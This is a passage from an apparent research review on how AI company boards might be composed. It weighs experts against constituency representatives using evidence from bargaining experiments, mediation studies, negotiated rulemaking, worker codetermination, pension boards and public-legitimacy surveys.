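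Toughness gets in the way of trades that would help both groups. Suppose the investors value getting their way on the release date at 80 points and on an outside safety test at 20, while the staff value the test at 80 and the date at 20. If their representatives split the difference on both issues, each side gets 50 points. If the investors choose the date and the staff choose the test, each side gets 80. But to find that trade, each representative has to admit that one issue matters less to their group, and then give way on it completely. Staff who hear only that their representative conceded the release date may see this as surrender.

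Druckman's correlations support the claim that representatives yield less and take longer, but they don't measure the total value of the deals. Lingo and colleagues did measure it and found no significant loss. It is therefore plausible that constituency pressure makes representatives miss trades, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

Druckman compared the experiments with the largest and smallest effects to see when the pressure on representatives is strong. Representatives were hardest to move when their teammates watched the bargaining, when the people they answered to ranked above them, and when they saw the task as a contest. Teammates were present in the experiment with the largest effect (a correlation of 0.53). In one with almost no effect (0.05), they were absent and had no authority over the representative. In the unusual experiment where representatives yielded more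 than others, they had approached the bargaining cooperatively. Druckman also lists the lack of an obvious way to settle without seeming to concede too much, although one of the larger effects came from an experiment that offered one. He presents all these conditions as ideas for further experiments, since the studies also differed in many other ways.

A board can change several of them. It can meet in private and publish its reasons afterwards, so that members answer for the whole package and don't have to perform at each step. This makes the board less open, and a group that already distrusts the company may not accept it. On average, the effect of an audience was about as modest as that of representation. It was largest where negotiators risked embarrassment or a financial penalty, so what the group can do to its representative may matter more than whether it can watch.

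Preparation is probably a better place to start. In the experiments that Druckman reviewed, people who had planned a strategy beforehand, usually with their own side, yielded less than people who had studied the issues. A board could therefore brief all its members together on the safety tests before each consults their group. Deadlines also made negotiators yield more and settle sooner, but they are risky for an AI board. A member under time pressure may give way on the safety test as readily as on the date, and the company often controls the timetable.

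These conditions have a larger effect when combined. Druckman compared his averages with results from a simulated international conference on industrial emissions standards, which he ran once with scientists and once with experienced diplomats. Some delegates negotiated under every condition likely to prevent compromise: they were their country's main representative, had to defend positions tied to a national ideology, prepared strategies, and faced heavy media coverage with no deadline in the final stage. Others negotiated under the opposite conditions and also received a settlement proposed by a mediator. The two groups differed more in their willingness to compromise than the single conditions had produced in separate experiments. Because everything changed at once, we can't tell how much the mediator's proposal contributed, but the effects aren't limited to students.

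### A mediator in the laboratory

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model by Hörner and colleagues in which a mediator prevents fights by hearing each side in confidence and concealing part of what it learns. The 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, earned an average of $28 for about 90 minutes.

In each round, two players had to divide 100 points. Each was secretly strong or weak. If they failed to agree, the prize shrank to 70. Players of equal strength then got 35 each, while a strong player facing a weak one took all 70. In one version of the game, players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they sent the messages to a computer, which recommended a division or refused to mediate. Everyone could read the computer's rules, which came from the theory.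 In a third version, another participant acted as mediator and could recommend anything.

When half the players were strong, the computer always proposed an equal split to two players who both said they were weak. If only one claimed to be strong, it proposed 70 to 30 in that player's favour five times in eight, and an equal split otherwise. If both claimed to be strong, it proposed an equal split half the time and did not mediate the other half. If everyone had told the truth and accepted every proposal, 87.5 per cent of disputes would have ended in agreement. When only a third of the players were strong, the best rules were different and the corresponding figure was 77.8 per cent.

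| How the players communicated | Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | Disputes settled (half strong) | Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | Disputes settled (a third strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 31% | 57% | 30% | 49% |
| Through another participant | 38% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Through the computer | 57% | 55% | 64% | 46% |

The computer made weak players far more willing to admit their weakness, as the theory predicts, but it settled no more disputes than direct talk did. This was partly because many weak players still lied, and the computer had to refuse more often when both sides claimed to be strong. The other main reason was that strong players who had told the truth turned down more than a third of the equal splits they were offered.

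The odds help explain their refusals. If half the players are strong and everyone tells the truth, a strong player who is offered an equal split can expect exactly 50 points from either accepting or fighting, and so has no positive reason to accept, as in Hörner and colleagues' own model. If four in ten weak players lie, the opponent is more likely to be weak, and a fight yields about 51 points on average. Accepting would then give the strong player only one point less, while refusing destroys 30 points of the prize. And if other strong players are likely to refuse, accepting makes a difference only when the opponent is weak, and fighting a weak opponent yields 70 points.

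Casella and colleagues prove that this weakness does not depend on the numbers they chose. Whenever the best rules depend on hiding one side's strength from the other, the strong side's best response is to refuse if any lying is expected. In the experiment, strong players still accepted almost 60 per cent of equal splits. But only five of the 72 participants in this part of the experiment always behaved as the theory's most peaceful outcome requires.

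Rules that concealed nothing would be more robust. With half the players strong, the mediator would always propose a 70 to 30 split when only one side claimed to be strong, and would refuse to mediate four times in five when both did. The theoretical rate of agreement would fall from 87.5 to 80 per cent, but an honest strong player who was offered an equal split would have a clear reason to accept it, even if a few others lied. Casella and colleagues didn't test these rules, but they used rules without concealment when a third of the players were strong, and direct talk still did as well as mediation. Both strong and weak players lied about their strength in that version, so removing the concealment would solve only part of the problem.

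This suggests that a mediator on or beside an AI board should leave some margin in any proposal. A package that investors and staff each find barely better than a fight will fail if either has slightly misjudged the other. The gain in honesty is useful in itself, because a board that knows what its members would accept can look for better terms. The players in this game had no chance to do that.

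The participants who acted as mediators did worst, settling significantly fewer disputes than the players did by talking directly. The gap was largest when at least one player was weak. But these mediators were untrained, worked with strangers for one round at a time, and couldn't build a reputation. They could only pass on a number, whereas a working mediator can ask questions, explain an offer and suggest a new issue to trade. The result is a reason not to give the job to a board member just because they are neutral, but it is little evidence about how trained mediators would do.

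Concealment can work, as it did in an earlier experiment by Blume and others that Casella and colleagues describe. Only one side had private information, as when staff know more than a board about a model's risks. The mediator scrambled some messages, which led more people to tell the truth and moderately improved the results. People may trust a confidential channel more easily when they only have to decide whether to be honest, without also guessing whether an opponent has lied.

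### Whether members favour those who appointed them

International arbitration offers a test of whether panel members favour the side that appointed them, even when their job is to judge impartially. Each side usually appoints one of three arbitrators, and the third acts as chair. All three have a duty to be impartial, much as directors nominated by investors or workers have a duty to the whole company.

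An arbitrator may side with the party that appointed them for two reasons. The party may have picked someone who already agreed with it (a *selection effect*), or the appointment itself may have influenced the arbitrator (an *affiliation effect*). Researchers can't easily separate the two using past cases, because parties don't choose arbitrators at random. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) therefore gave practising arbitrators an imaginary dispute and randomly told some that one of the parties had appointed them, while the others didn't know who had. All of them then said how the parties should divide the costs of the arbitration.

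Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators* reports experimental results for 266 participants. Arbitrators who knew that a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay. The experiment assigned the appointing party at random, so selection can't explain the difference. The participants were professionals with a duty of impartiality and had no money at stake in their answers. However, the experiment asked about costs, over which arbitrators have a lot of discretion. It also asked each person alone, so it can't show whether two opposed appointees would cancel each other out or whether the chair would correct for both.

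Real cases are consistent with some bias. *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (Van den Berg, 2015) defends an earlier finding that, in disputes between foreign investors and states, every separate opinion by a party-appointed arbitrator came from the losing side's appointee. *A question of impartiality* (Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay) examined 117 dissents and found a significant link with appointment by the losing side, but none with the arbitrators' nationality or gender, or with whether an investor or a state had appointed them. If neither selection nor affiliation tied arbitrators' views to the side that appointed them, the winning side's appointees should dissent too.

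Yet dissent is uncommon. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator*, notes that 78 per cent of the awards in van den Berg's sample were unanimous, as were about 84 per cent in an earlier study by Puig. She argues that if appointees were simply partisans, we might expect the loser's appointee to dissent every time. She also objects that both studies counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the result. Of the 54 opinions that Puig examined, 35 favoured the appointing side, and in the other 19 it was unclear which side the opinion favoured.

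But unanimity doesn't rule out bias. Rogers acknowledges that some people suspect an appointee may agree to a ruling against the appointer in exchange for lower damages, and the count of dissents would not reveal such a bargain. The dissents and the experiment are easiest to reconcile if most appointees lean somewhat towards their appointer but usually accept a clear case against that party. That would be a milder problem than capture, but it would matter most in close cases, and many decisions about releasing AI models are close.

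Pressure from the appointing party can add to an appointee's bias towards it. Rogers recounts that before a former federal judge accepted appointment in a case a Canadian investor had brought against the United States, US officials met him and told him that the country could lose the North American Free Trade Agreement if it lost the case. He later said that he had felt the pressure. The United States won, and although this doesn't show that the pressure affected his vote, the losing side had good reason to doubt the result.

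One remedy is *blind appointment*, under which arbitrators don't know which side chose them. It can remove an affiliation effect but not a selection effect, because a party can still choose someone who already sympathises with it. It would be hard to use for a governing board, whose members work with the company for years and soon learn who backed them. It would be easier to use for a panel that rules on complaints about an AI company. The company and the affected groups could each propose names, and an outside office could choose from both lists without telling the members who proposed them.

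Rogers would keep party appointments and be open about what they are for. She thinks an appointee makes sure the tribunal hears the party's case properly, resists pressure to conform, and balances the appointee on the other side. Dewatripont and Tirole similarly argue that opposed advocates find more evidence than a neutral investigator, though Rogers's advocates also vote. Party appointment works less well on a board where one interest has more appointees than the others. Three independent experts chosen by investors and one chosen by staff may all mean to be fair, but if each leans a little towards their appointer, the board will lean towards the investors.

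### What changes in a boardroom

Most participants in the bargaining experiments spent no more than two hours defending a position that a researcher had given them, whereas real representatives care more about their positions. Druckman compares two experiments on the effect of starting further apart. The distance between starting positions had a correlation of only 0.15 with unwillingness to yield when participants had learned their positions in the laboratory, but 0.74 when they brought their own opinions on social issues. A union official who believes that a model endangers members' jobs may therefore be much harder to move than a student playing that role. But board members also meet repeatedly, so they can return a concession months later and learn whom to trust. The short experiments leave out both this conviction and the repeated meetings, and it isn't clear which has the stronger effect.

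The number of sides also matters. In a two-sided negotiation, either side can block an agreement. On a nine-member board that decides by majority, a member under pressure from a group can vote no to satisfy that group without stopping the others. The experiments on constituency pressure are therefore most relevant to boards that require unanimity or give some members a veto. Under majority rule, the harder problem may be a bloc large enough to make decisions without bargaining with other members.

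In the negotiations over land and money, participants also knew what each outcome was worth to them. Nobody had to work out from incomplete tests whether an AI model could help an attacker, or notice that a test was badly designed. These negotiations therefore didn't test the task for which a board would most want independent experts, and none of the experiments gave experts and representatives the same decision. To compare them fairly, an experimenter could give randomly formed boards of each kind the same release decision, which would involve both test results with a correct interpretation and a conflict of interests with no correct resolution. This could show whether representatives misread the evidence more often than experts, and whether the affected groups were less willing to accept the experts' decisions.

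## Field studies of mediators, negotiated rules and mixed boards

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from real decisions that happen to allow a comparison. Researchers have found these in the used-car trade, US environmental regulation, German company law and American pension funds. The people involved had money, jobs or careers at stake, and many of them dealt with one another for years. None of this evidence is about AI. Nobody assigned board members at random either, so the strength of each study depends on how sound its comparison is.

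### Mediators in the used-car trade

US car dealers buy much of their stock at wholesale auctions, where each car gets about 90 seconds. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum, an employee of the auction house phones the seller with the bid, then carries offers between the seller and the bidder until one of them accepts or gives up. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) analysed 78,950 of these negotiations, handled by 119 employees at six auction houses between 2006 and 2010. Cars that sold this way sold for $5,659 on average.

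Among these mediators, one who ranked above only a quarter of the group closed 41 per cent of deals, while one who ranked above three-quarters closed 75 per cent. Part of this gap comes from differences in their cases. Sellers often have a regular contact at the auction house, who mediates if free, and otherwise whoever is available takes the call. The assignment is therefore partly random, but Larsen and colleagues found that better mediators tended to get slightly easier cases, with higher bids, lower minimums and people more inclined to agree. With five different sets of controls for things like the car, the date, the buyer and the seller, the gap was never below 22.03 percentage points. When they shuffled the outcomes among the mediators at random, the gap was only about 6 points, so luck can't explain most of the observed gap. The mediators had no detectable effect on the price.

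| | Weakest third of mediators | Middle third | Strongest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the first round | 34.1% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| Talks continue after a first-round refusal | 64.3% | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| Deals closed overall | 46.5% | 58.7% | 70.4% |

Skilled mediators got agreement early. If the weakest third had matched the strongest third's rate of first-round agreement, with nothing else changed, they would have closed 73 per cent of deals. Early agreement therefore accounts for the whole difference in the share of deals the two groups closed. The strongest third succeeded even though their talks ended sooner when the first round brought no agreement.

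Ending talks sooner may be part of a mediator's skill. In the model by Hörner and colleagues, a mediator has to be able to quit. Larsen and colleagues argue similarly that people have less reason to be honest about their limits at the start if they expect the mediator to keep trying. The figures can't confirm this, because pairs who still disagree after a good mediator's first call are probably harder cases.

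*Mediation in Bargaining*, an earlier draft by Larsen, Lu and Zhang (2020), describes one mediator's method. A seller was willing to take $3,200. The mediator told the buyer that the seller wanted $3,600, the buyer refused to pay more than $3,200, and the mediator then told each of them that the other had accepted. Both thought they had set the price. A mediator who did this on a board would lose the members' trust, because they would soon tell each other what they had heard. The draft also reports that each extra year a mediator had spent in the job was associated with an 8.36 per cent higher chance of a deal, though this may partly be because weak mediators leave sooner.

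As in the laboratory, neutrality alone did not make someone a good mediator. All 119 mediators worked for auction houses that wanted as many sales as possible, whichever side the price favoured, yet they differed widely in how well they mediated. Every negotiation in the data had a mediator, so the study can't show how many deals the two sides would have made without one. It also covers only two parties bargaining over price, with no other issues to trade.

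An AI board would struggle to identify a good mediator from the few disputes it sees itself. The car mediators averaged 663 negotiations each. In only twelve disputes, a mediator who settles 60 per cent in the long run could easily settle as few as five or as many as nine. The board would have to rely on the mediator's record elsewhere, such as in labour or environmental disputes, and hope that the skill carries over.

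An AI company would also have to decide what counts as success. The auction houses judge mediators by completed sales, so a sale that hardly benefits anyone counts as much as a valuable one. Larsen and colleagues estimated how much potential gain each group of mediators failed to realise. The results suggest that the best mediators saved some valuable deals from failing, especially for sellers with large fleets, but the margins of error overlap, so the extra deals may have been worth little. An AI company that rewarded mediators for the number of disputes settled might get weak compromises on safety, because these would count as much as good ones.

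### Letting the affected groups write the rule

In *negotiated rulemaking*, a US agency lets the groups a regulation will affect write the first draft. It seats companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff on a committee, usually with a facilitator, and the committee looks for a text that everyone accepts. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes members weighing their priorities and trading one for another. The agency then normally publishes the text for public comment. Under the ordinary procedure, officials write the draft and hear from the same groups afterwards. Comparing the two procedures therefore roughly compares representatives who have a facilitator with experts who consult, although the agency makes the final decision in both.

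Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. Coglianese (1997) tested both promises in *Assessing Consensus*. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had issued only 35 negotiated rules, out of more than 47,000 final rules since 1983. Twelve of the 35 came from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so he concentrated on that agency.

An earlier study estimated that negotiation saved 11 months, but it included only four negotiated rules. Coglianese found that all 12 negotiated rules took an average of 1,013 days from the announcement of the committee to the final rule, compared with 1,108 days for the EPA rules that the earlier study used as a baseline. Even this difference of about three months probably overstates the time saved, because an agency does months of preparation before it announces a committee. Committee members also have to put in far more concentrated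 work than they would under the ordinary procedure.

The promise about lawsuits rested on a widely repeated claim that opponents took 80 per cent of EPA rules to court. Coglianese traced it to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. Court records showed challenges to 26 per cent of all EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991, and to 35 per cent of the significant rules under two major environmental laws from 1980 to 1991. Six of the 12 negotiated rules ended up in court.

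Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate of legal challenge for negotiated rules were also 35 per cent, six or more of the 12 would be challenged about one time in five. But the US government had claimed that negotiation reduced the rate to 20 per cent, and at that rate six or more challenges would occur only about one time in 50. This is strong evidence against the claimed reduction but only weak evidence of an increase.

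The agency also chose which rules to negotiate, so the two groups of rules may have differed from the start. Coglianese argues that this probably helped negotiation, since officials have little reason to pick a rule if the parties seem unlikely to agree on it. Of the negotiated rules, 33 per cent were of major economic importance, against 29 per cent of other significant rules.

The lawsuits show two ways a consensus can fail. An asbestos industry association signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then sued over the final rule, in part because the EPA had not defined a safe level of exposure. Signing evidently didn't stop the group from trying to get more in court. In the talks on wood furniture coatings, environmental groups worried that manufacturers would switch to other harmful chemicals, so the committee agreed to list some of these as "of potential concern". Three chemical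 trade associations that had no seat on the committee sued over the list. The furniture makers didn't use those chemicals at the time, so they could easily accept a list that burdened companies not represented on the committee. A board of representatives at an AI company could likewise make agreements that burden groups without a seat.

Philip Harter, whom FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?* calls the principal architect of the law on negotiated rulemaking, disputed these results. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises his reply. He objected that Coglianese used the wrong start and end dates and counted an abandoned negotiation as a completed one. After correcting for both, he calculated that negotiation cut the time needed to make a rule by about 32 per cent. He added that every rule challenged in court differed from what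 the committee had agreed, so the lawsuits might be a response to the agency's changes.

The average time is sensitive to single cases. One rule, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took 2,528 days after a party left the talks. Excluding it lowers the average to 876 days for the other 11 rules and raises the time saved from 9 to 21 per cent. But an agency that starts a negotiation can't know whether someone will walk out, so a fair estimate of how long negotiation takes should include the failures. On lawsuits, Coglianese replied that outsiders had challenged rules that the committee members found acceptable. Coglianese (2001) maintains in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that none of Harter's criticisms undercuts the original findings. Harter's point about departures from the agreement still matters for an advisory panel, whose members may feel free to attack a decision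 once the company has altered their text.

Others thought speed and lawsuits were the wrong tests. Kerwin and Langbein interviewed about 100 participants in eight EPA negotiations, then asked the same questions of people involved in six ordinary EPA rules matched for subject, complexity and degree of conflict. Freeman and Langbein report that those who had negotiated were more satisfied with the process and the rule, and said they had learned more. The difference in satisfaction remained after the researchers allowed for how much each rule benefited the person's own organisation. Freeman and Langbein call this a legitimacy benefit, meaning that a rule is more acceptable to the people who helped develop it.

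That is a narrow form of input legitimacy, since it leaves out everyone who wasn't involved. The interviews also have weaknesses. Coglianese notes that only six of the 101 people in the first round came from the one negotiation that had failed, and that in early results from the second round, 85 per cent of negotiators and 76 per cent of the others said the benefits at least equalled the costs, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. People who have spent months on a negotiation may also want to believe that it was worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein think this hardly matters, because acceptance is useful whatever its psychological cause. Their reply is reasonable if the aim is to avoid conflict, but it doesn't show that the rules were better.

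In the interviews, representatives who had negotiated said that they settled nearly 80 per cent of the issues by bargaining or by looking at data and analysis. They named the other participants as a source of learning almost four times as often as they named the EPA. So representatives can work with scientific evidence, and can teach one another, when they have months to do it. Several interviewees, however, said the volume and complexity of the information made it hard to absorb.

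Most committees also softened the requirement for consensus. About half of the people interviewed said that consensus meant unanimity, but 36 per cent described something looser, such as a text that everyone could live with. A member could then satisfy the group they represented by objecting to one point, and still accept the whole package. Much of the bargaining took place informally. Only two of the 82 answers about these side conversations were that they had achieved nothing, and fewer than one person in ten objected to their secrecy. The calculation in which five members reach unanimity only a third of the time therefore overstates how hard consensus was for these committees.

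Unequal resources were a more serious problem. Large businesses spent an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260. The groups were so small that this difference isn't statistically significant, but it fits other answers. No environmental representative reported having all the information they needed, whereas 70 per cent of the business representatives who answered did. Forty-one per cent of environmental representatives thought they had little or no influence on the rule, compared with 8 per cent of those from general business.

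Freeman and Langbein point out that the ordinary procedure had similar disparities, and conclude that negotiation doesn't make them worse. But Langbein later found, in *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (2002), that negotiation made the agency more responsive to the people affected but may have produced more unequal outcomes. A reviewer in the online law journal Jotwell regards negotiated rulemaking as a form of capture, but adds that regulated companies may have captured the ordinary procedure too, because they have more information and more reason to spend money on it. An AI company that seats a small rights group next to its largest investor should expect the same imbalance, which strengthens the case for giving representatives their own budget.

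### Workers on company boards

Unlike the members of a rulemaking committee, who disperse when its work is done, workers' representatives on a company board stay for years. German stock corporations have a management board, which runs the company, and a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the managers. Under a system called *codetermination*, employees elect some members of the supervisory board. Until 1994, the law reserved a third of the seats for these members in most stock corporations, including small ones. A reform then removed this requirement for companies with fewer than 500 employees that incorporated after 10 August 1994, while older ones had to keep their worker directors.

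Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, used this date as a natural experiment, an event that sorts similar cases into different groups almost at random. Companies that incorporated shortly before the reform should be much like those that incorporated shortly after it, except that they have worker directors. Younger companies might still differ for other reasons, such as the state of the economy when they started, so the researchers made the same before-and-after comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules the reform didn't change.

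Many economists expected worker directors to reduce investment. If owners spend 10 million euros on machinery that would be worth little anywhere else, workers with power on the board can then demand higher pay, and the owners can't threaten to take the machinery away. Owners who foresee this will invest less. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A similar fear arises when an AI company considers giving its staff board seats while raising money for data centres.

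The German companies did the opposite of what the theory predicts. Those with worker directors built up more capital, both in total and per worker. They didn't pay higher wages than expected or share more of their profits with workers. They outsourced less work and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce. Having worker directors had no clear effect on profitability or the cost of borrowing. Jäger and his co-authors suggest two explanations, both consistent with the data. Worker directors may have bargained for investment instead of pay, or regular contact in the boardroom may have made cooperation easier.

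Later studies found similarly modest effects. In *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020) found that Norwegian companies with worker directors paid more, but that the difference almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for company size and union membership. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed studies of individual companies and found effects that were close to zero or small and positive. They also examined national codetermination reforms between the 1960s and the 2010s, and found no effect on the economy or on the quality of relations between workers and employers. Worker directors therefore don't seem to bring conflict into a company or remove it.

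One reason the effects are so small is that these laws give workers little power. With a third of the seats, workers' representatives can ask questions, see documents and argue, but the shareholders' members can outvote them. Countries with such laws also tend to have other ways for workers to be heard, including strong unions and, in Germany, elected works councils. A third of the seats might change more at an AI company whose staff have no union, or it might change nothing because the staff's representatives would have no support outside the boardroom.

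The evidence is weaker for boards on which workers have as many seats as shareholders, which German law requires of companies with more than 2,000 employees. Gorton and Schmid (2004), in *Capital, Labor, and the Firm*, found that these companies had stock market valuations 31 per cent lower than those where workers had a third of the seats. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2018), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, found that equal representation protected skilled workers, but not unskilled ones, from layoffs when their industry did badly, in return for wages about 3.3 per cent lower. They also found that shareholders were no worse off. Both comparisons are less reliable than the one based on the 1994 reform, because companies with equal representation are also larger. But the second suggests that worker representation may help some workers more than others. The same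 could happen if an AI company's researchers and its contract data labellers shared one representative.

### Who sits on a pension board

Worker directors know their company from the inside, but many other representatives have to judge matters outside their experience. US public pension funds, which invest the retirement savings of teachers, police officers and other public employees, show the problems this can cause. Their hybrid boards typically include state officials (such as a treasurer who sits by virtue of the office), employees or pensioners elected by the fund's members, and members of the public appointed by a politician.

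In *Political Representation and Governance*, Andonov, Hochberg and Rauh (2018) compared these boards by the returns on their private equity investments, which are stakes in funds that buy companies not listed on a stock exchange. Returns on these funds vary widely, so the choice of fund matters. State laws often fixed the make-up of a board decades ago, so its current mix is unlikely to be a response to recent results. Other differences between states, such as political culture, might still affect both the law and the returns.

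Funds with more state officials on the board earned lower returns. Funds with boards dominated by elected fund members also did worse, but by less. Both kinds of trustee represent someone and both might know too little about finance, so the researchers looked at trustees' education and careers to separate the two effects. The elected members had less financial experience, which explained their funds' weaker results. State officials had relatively strong financial backgrounds, but their funds still did worst.

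The officials' interests therefore seem to be the problem. Part of the shortfall came from poor investments that would make sense politically, and it was larger where officials had received more campaign money from the finance industry. Some of it thus looks like capture, although the data can't show what any official was thinking. This is also a reason not to treat a public official as a neutral guardian of the public interest. A government seat on an AI company's board could bring expertise along with pressure to favour local jobs, a national champion or a donor.

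Training, independent advisers or a few expert colleagues might make up for elected members' lack of financial experience without taking away anyone's vote. The study doesn't test these remedies, and an adviser whom the staff choose may give the staff more influence. Still, the better-qualified officials did worse, which weakens the case for excluding elected representatives for their lack of technical expertise.

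Research on ordinary companies gives little reason to think that independence alone is enough. Bhagat and Black (2002), in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that US companies with more independent boards did no better over time. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because struggling companies often add independent directors. Nguyen and Nielsen (2010), in *The Value of Independent Directors*, avoided this problem by studying sudden deaths, which companies don't choose, and found that share prices fell by 0.85 per cent on average when an independent director died. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, studied new rules that forced some US companies to add outsiders. Performance improved where outsiders could easily get information about the business and worsened where they couldn't. An AI developer's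 most important facts may be in unpublished test results that few people can interpret, so it looks more like the companies where performance worsened. Independent directors there would need their own staff and direct access to the safety testers.

### Boards that decide on rare disasters

All these studies measure things that happen often, such as sales, lawsuits, wages and returns. A board that decides whether to release a dangerous AI model may face a disaster once or never, so its record will be weak evidence of its quality. Suppose a good board runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe each year and a bad one runs 2 per cent. After ten years, 90 per cent of the good boards and 82 per cent of the bad ones would have had no catastrophe. A researcher would need to follow roughly 240 boards of each kind for the whole decade to detect that difference reliably, and there are far fewer major AI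 developers than that.

The most direct evidence on a rare disaster comes from banks. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the crisis of 2007 and 2008. These banks did slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. The directors may have served shareholders sensibly, given what anyone knew at the time, because shareholders gain from risks whose worst losses fall partly on others. If so, experts on an AI board could understand a danger and still accept too much of it, unless they also had a duty to the people it would harm.

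The findings about information and incentives are the most likely to apply to an AI organisation's board. Poorly funded representatives lacked scientific information even about a known hazard such as asbestos, and they would probably be at a greater disadvantage when the hazard is new and disputed. Outsiders' dependence on access to information should matter at least as much. The influence of campaign money on pension boards is also relevant, because a politician who approves a risky release can claim the benefits now, and any disaster may come after the next election.

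The German results apply only partly to AI organisations. They make it less plausible that a minority of staff seats would deter investment or paralyse a company. They don't show that staff directors would stop a dangerous release, and the 1994 reform affected small companies whose decisions rarely threatened anyone outside them.

The evidence from the car auctions applies least to AI boards. A dealer and a seller bear nearly all the consequences of the price they agree on, so their agreement is a fair sign that the deal is good. But when investors, staff and customers agree to release a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, most of the people at risk have had no part in the bargain. A skilled mediator could make that agreement easier to reach without making it any safer. A board might therefore use mediation for disputes over access, timing and who pays for testing, but keep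 a separate safety threshold that the parties can't negotiate.

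## Surveys on which kind of board people accept

Most people whom a dangerous AI model would put at risk will never sit on a board or choose anyone who does. Whether they accept a board's decisions depends on what they believe about the board. Researchers have studied whether people more readily accept decisions from experts, representatives or ordinary citizens, but few have compared all three.

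### Experts and juries on Facebook

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) compared four ways of deciding whether a disputed post should stay on Facebook: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts (much like Meta's Oversight Board), or a "digital jury" of randomly chosen users. The 93 participants were US Facebook users who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

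Each participant judged four decisions, one from each process. The posts involved hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation, and the researchers had picked them because an earlier group of users disagreed about whether to remove them. The researchers randomly assigned which post went with which process, and whether the post stayed up or came down. Participants learned only at the end that the decisions were invented. After each decision they rated five statements from 1 to 5: that they were satisfied with it, that the process could be trusted, that it could be fair and impartial, that Facebook should keep using it, and that it should have the authority to decide. The ratings add up to a score between 5 and 25.

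The expert panel scored 1.68 points higher than the jury and 1.81 points higher than the algorithm. Its lead of 1.02 points over the contractor could have been chance. Pan and colleagues had predicted that the jury would beat the experts, partly because Americans tend to prefer juries to judges in court. With so few participants, the gap between the panel and the jury has a standard error of 0.61, so it could be anything from about half a point to nearly three.

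Participants also named the processes they trusted most and least, and a few named more than one.

| Process | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| Digital jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Paid contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |

About half of respondents thought the algorithm was the most impartial, but it was also among the least trusted. People evidently want more from a decision-maker than impartiality.

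Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who had made it. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement added 1.87 points to the score, slightly more than the whole gap between experts and jury, and the two ends of the scale differed by about 7.4 points. By these estimates, someone who strongly agreed with a jury's decision would rate the jury nearly six points higher than an expert panel whose decision they strongly opposed. The experts' advantage was about the same whether or not people liked the result. An expert panel might therefore make an unpopular AI release a little more acceptable, but it would not bring the release's supporters and opponents closer together.

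A quarter of the participants valued the experts' training. Thirty per cent worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent that nobody would vet the jurors properly. Only 8 per cent of those who thought the expert panel the most impartial process gave its independence as a reason. Independence still mattered, since a quarter of all participants feared that contractors would carry out Facebook's agenda, while only 2 per cent feared this of the experts. Participants may have assumed that an expert panel would be independent, and they might not assume this of a panel that an AI company picks and pays itself.

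The experiment compares experts with randomly chosen citizens and leaves out constituency representatives. One participant said that some kind of selection process would make a difference, so elected users might have done better than randomly chosen ones. This is also a reason to be cautious about choosing board members by lot.

Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent expert panel draft the moderation rules, but this goes further than their evidence, because their participants judged only how each process applied existing rules. People might trust experts to decide whether a post breaks a rule against hate speech and still want a say in what the rule forbids. An AI board likewise makes a rule when it sets a limit on acceptable risk, and applies it when it decides whether a particular model exceeds that limit.

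### Confidence in ICANN's mixed board

The best survey evidence on boards with constituency seats concerns ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which has coordinated the internet's names and addresses since 1998. Groups within ICANN, including domain-name businesses, technical bodies and internet users, choose seven of the 16 voting directors. A nominating committee, made up largely of delegates from the same groups, chooses eight more, and the chief executive holds the last seat.

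In 2018 and 2019, Jongen and Scholte interviewed 529 people involved in internet governance for *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021). They interviewed all 30 people who had served on ICANN's board between 2015 and 2018, 132 staff, 305 members of the groups that take part in ICANN's policymaking (its "community"), and 62 informed outsiders. They asked, "How much confidence do you have in the current workings of ICANN overall?", with answers on a scale from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). With other researchers, they also surveyed 860 political and social leaders, most of them in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia, South Africa and the United States.

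Jongen and Scholte describe confidence in ICANN as strong among its board and staff and moderate to high across its community. Confidence was lower among people less closely involved with the organisation. About half of the outside leaders had no opinion of ICANN, but those who did often trusted it as much as other global institutions, and sometimes more. Jongen and Scholte didn't survey the general public, because they thought too few people had heard of ICANN.

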